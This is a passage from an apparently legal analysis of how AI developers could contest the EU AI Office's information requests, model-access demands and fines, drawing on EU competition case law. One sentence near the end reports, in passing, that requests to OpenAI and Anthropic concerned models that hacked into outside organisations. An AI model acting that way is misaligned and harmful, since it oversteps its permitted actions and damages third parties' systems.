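In the French banks' case, the Court held that a national court could still ask it whether guidelines were valid, even though the banks could not have sued directly. It then examined the guidelines and upheld them. AI developers will find this route hard to use. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, so few disputes about its guidelines will start before a national court. A copyright case against a developer might be an exception.

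Guidelines can also bind the institution that writes them. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules of conduct, and may breach the principle of equal treatment if it departs from them without good reason. This probably helps signatories most, because the Commission has told them that enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code, while it has told companies that refuse to sign only that they "may" get more requests.

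It is less clear whether a company can challenge a request for information. Clifford Chance's *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's Cement judgments* (2016) distinguishes formal demands under competition law from the more common "simple" request letters. A company can refuse to answer a simple request, so it has nothing binding to challenge, although the Commission may fine it for a misleading answer.

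Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", but *The AI Act's GPAI Code* notes that the Act lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply with a request. The risk of a fine makes the request look binding, and EU courts give more weight to an act's substance than to its title. The General Court would therefore probably hear a challenge, though it has not yet ruled on the point. This uncertainty is a reason to sue early. If the request was open to challenge and the company missed the two-month deadline, it might be unable to contest the request later, when the Commission fined it for not answering.

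| What the Commission does | Can the company go to court? |
|---|---|
| Publishes the warning in its guidelines | Almost certainly not directly |
| Sends a request for information | Probably, but no court has decided |
| Demands access to a model by formal decision | Yes |
| Opens proceedings or sends preliminary findings | Probably not until a final decision |
| Orders urgent interim measures | Yes |
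| Imposes a fine | Yes, and the court may cancel, reduce or increase it |

The fourth row follows from *IBM v Commission* (1981), in which the Court of Justice refused to review steps that only prepared for a final decision. If the Commission opens formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies probably could not challenge the decision to open them.

### The cement case and the duty to give reasons

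A company's best argument against an information request is probably that the Commission didn't explain it properly. In 2011 the Commission demanded details from cement manufacturers about many transactions in twelve countries over ten years, according to Lexgo's *Court of Justice annulled Commission's requests for information in cement cartel case*. The companies objected that they couldn't tell what they were suspected of.

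The companies lost at first in the General Court. According to Mondaq's *Court of Justice invalidates European Commission request for information in cartel investigation*, that court found some questions "relatively vague" but thought the Commission's reasons had a "minimum degree of clarity". The Court of Justice annulled the requests for information on appeal in *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016) and three parallel cases, holding that brief, vague and generic reasons were not enough.

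The Commission had relied on earlier rulings about surprise inspections, where courts had accepted less detail. The comparison failed largely because an inspection usually comes at the start of a case, when officials know little. By 2011 the Commission had already inspected the cement companies and opened proceedings against them, so it could have been more precise. The Commission doesn't have to reveal everything it knows or provide a full legal analysis, as Competition Policy International (2016) notes, but it must clearly indicate the suspicions it intends to investigate.

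This reasoning helps a company that has received many requests. The AI Office can plausibly word its first request in general terms, but by the fifth request it has four sets of answers and should be able to say what information is still missing.

The Commission would reply that cement is the wrong comparison. In a competition case, according to A&O Shearman's *The EU Commission should provide concrete reasons for requesting information*, a formal request may seek only information that could help investigate a suspected infringement. Article 91 of the AI Act is broader and covers information necessary to assess whether a provider complies, even if the Commission doesn't suspect an infringement. The Commission must still state the purpose of each request, but "to assess compliance with Article 55" would fit almost any question about safety. A court could reasonably require the Commission to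 state a more specific purpose without requiring it to suspect a breach.

### Equal treatment

EU institutions must treat comparable situations alike unless they have an objective reason not to. Signatories and companies that refuse to sign have the same duties under the Act, so they look comparable. The Commission's reason for asking non-signatories extra questions is that it knows less about them, but this reason gets weaker with each full answer a company gives.

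In *Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine* (2008), a steelmaker complained that the EU's emissions trading scheme covered steel plants but not chemical or aluminium ones. The Court of Justice agreed that the industries were comparable but accepted the difference in treatment, partly because including tens of thousands of chemical installations would have made a new scheme hard to manage. The AI Office could similarly argue that its small staff has to concentrate on the companies it knows least about. But a shortage of staff would be a weak reason for sending more requests to a company that had already answered several.

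The argument is also hard to prove. A company usually doesn't know what the AI Office asked its competitors, or what they disclosed in meetings and model reports. If a signatory had already volunteered the same information, the Commission would have had no reason to request it.

### Proportionality

A request must also be no more burdensome than its purpose requires. Large companies rarely win on this ground. In 2021 the Court of Justice rejected Qualcomm's complaint that the Commission had sent it excessive questions in a competition case. Meta, the best-known company to refuse the AI code, challenged a demand for internal documents containing certain search terms. The General Court rejected that challenge in 2023, and Meta appealed.

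Challenging a deadline is more promising. In one of the cement cases in 2014, the General Court found that two weeks was too short for Schwenk Zement to answer one set of questions, and annulled that part of the demand. The appeal left the wider issue open. *Opinion of Advocate General Wahl* (Wahl, 2015) had listed proportionality and self-incrimination among the issues in a parallel case, but the Court of Justice decided all four cases solely on whether the Commission had given adequate reasons for its demands.

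A demand for access to a model might be easier to challenge as disproportionate than a questionnaire. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for these cases, allows access to extend to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. The Commission may also demand every level of access that the company's own employees have, and tell the company to stop logging what officials do. But the access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so a company could argue that a particular demand goes further than those aims justify. For example, officials who wanted to know whether a model refuses to help with a cyberattack would have to explain why they needed a copy of its weights.

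### Misuse of powers

The AI Office would be misusing its powers if it sent a company requests in order to punish it for refusing to sign, or to pressure it into signing. EU courts will annul an act for this reason if objective and consistent evidence shows that its main purpose differed from the official one. They seldom find such evidence, but they did in *Giuffrida v Council* (1976), where the Council had held a recruitment competition solely to give the post to a particular official.

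The Commission's public warning is weak evidence of a bad motive, because the Commission gave a legitimate reason in it for the extra requests. OSHA, by contrast, had written openly about using inspections as leverage. A company would probably need stronger evidence, such as an internal email saying the requests would stop once it signed. Such an email would be hard to obtain, since the implementing regulation excludes the Commission's internal documents from the file that companies may see.

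The timing of the Commission's requests could help a company's challenge. If the Commission sent requests every two months while the company stayed outside the code, then stopped the week the company signed, it would need to explain the change. The change might still be innocent if the company submitted a full safety framework the day it signed.

### When the Commission has to listen

The implementing regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, two weeks before the first formal requests. Its protections mostly apply late in a case, when the Commission is already considering a fine. Before then, the Commission can send requests and evaluate models without opening proceedings. It can also order urgent measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the company has broken the law.

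Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can ask to see the Commission's file only at this stage. It receives the documents cited in the findings, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually see the rest of the file, but they may not show the confidential parts to their client.

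A company that gets a burdensome request therefore can't use the file to find out whether its competitors got the same one. It can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline.

Extra requests also extend the period in which a company can be fined. The Commission normally has five years after a violation ends to impose a fine. Each request about that violation, or invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years. If a violation ended in March 2027, the deadline would be March 2032, but a request in March 2030 would move it to March 2035. A company that gets more requests than its competitors may therefore remain at risk of a fine for longer.

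### A fifth request in one year

A hypothetical developer declines to sign but sends the AI Office a full gap analysis in January. It answers four requests during the year. In November the Office sends a fifth, demanding the results of every internal safety test since 2024 within three weeks, "to assess compliance with Article 55". Each signatory with a similar model has received one request.

The Commission would have to show that it needed the information, that it had explained why, and that it had an objective reason for not asking signatories for it. The number of letters a company received wouldn't decide the case, since five short questions may take less work to answer than one long questionnaire. The following facts would probably matter most.

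| Fact in dispute | Better for the Commission | Better for the company |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted the request | A new model, an incident or a complaint | Nothing new since the fourth request |
| Earlier answers | They left a specific question open | They already covered the subject |
| What signatories disclosed | The same test results, in their model reports | Much less, and nobody asked them for more |
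| The stated purpose | Names the model and the missing information | Mentions only Article 55 |
| The deadline | The AI Office offered more time | It refused without giving a reason |

On the facts given, the company would have a good case that the reasons were inadequate. After a gap analysis and four sets of answers, officials should be able to say which tests they want and why. The company's equal-treatment argument would depend on what signatories had put in their model reports, and it probably couldn't find that out before suing. It would have no real evidence of misuse of powers.

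The Commission could avoid most of this trouble by making its request more specific. Suppose it wrote that the company had not said in its third answer whether outside testers examined the version released in June, and asked only for those test results. The company would probably lose a challenge to that request, even though it was the fifth it had received and signatories had received only one. EU law therefore seems to allow a regulator to question companies unequally, as long as it can tie each question to information it lacks.

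If the company sued, it would still have to answer unless a judge suspended the request. The cement makers waited three years for the first ruling and five for the final one, by which time the Commission had dropped the investigation. In that time, an AI developer would have replaced its models several times. If the Commission lost, it could also soon send a new request with a proper explanation.

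A lawsuit might still be worthwhile because it could reduce the number of later requests. In the earlier invented example, each request cost a company €5m. Winning years after answering the fifth request would not recover that money. But if the ruling led the AI Office to send three fewer requests a year, the company would save €15m annually. Such a ruling would also weaken the threat for every other company deciding whether to sign.

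### Who might sue first

The closest pending cases concern a different law, the Digital Services Act. *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court*, by Brandstätter and Crofts (2026), reports three actions over X's fine, registered on 16 February: one by Elon Musk, one by X.AI Holdings, and one by two X companies. In *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (2026), the company asks the General Court to annul the whole decision or, failing that, the part addressed to it. The case may clarify how far up a corporate group the Commission can direct a fine, which would matter to AI developers with complicated ownership, but it won't decide whether the Commission may question companies more closely for refusing to sign a code.

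The first case under the AI Act could come from a signatory. The AI Office's autumn requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned models that hacked into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) notes that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. If the Act doesn't cover models before release, the Commission may have had no power to ask about unreleased ones. According to Paul, Weiss, however, the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run, well before release. These guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and a court could reject it.

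A fine would raise the question of the code's status more directly. If the Commission fined a signatory and a non-signatory for the same violation, and reduced only the signatory's fine because of its commitments, the non-signatory could complain of unequal treatment. Its case would be harder than a complaint about extra requests, because Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account. The company would have to persuade the court that the Commission had given the signatory's commitments too much weight, or that Article 101 was unlawful.
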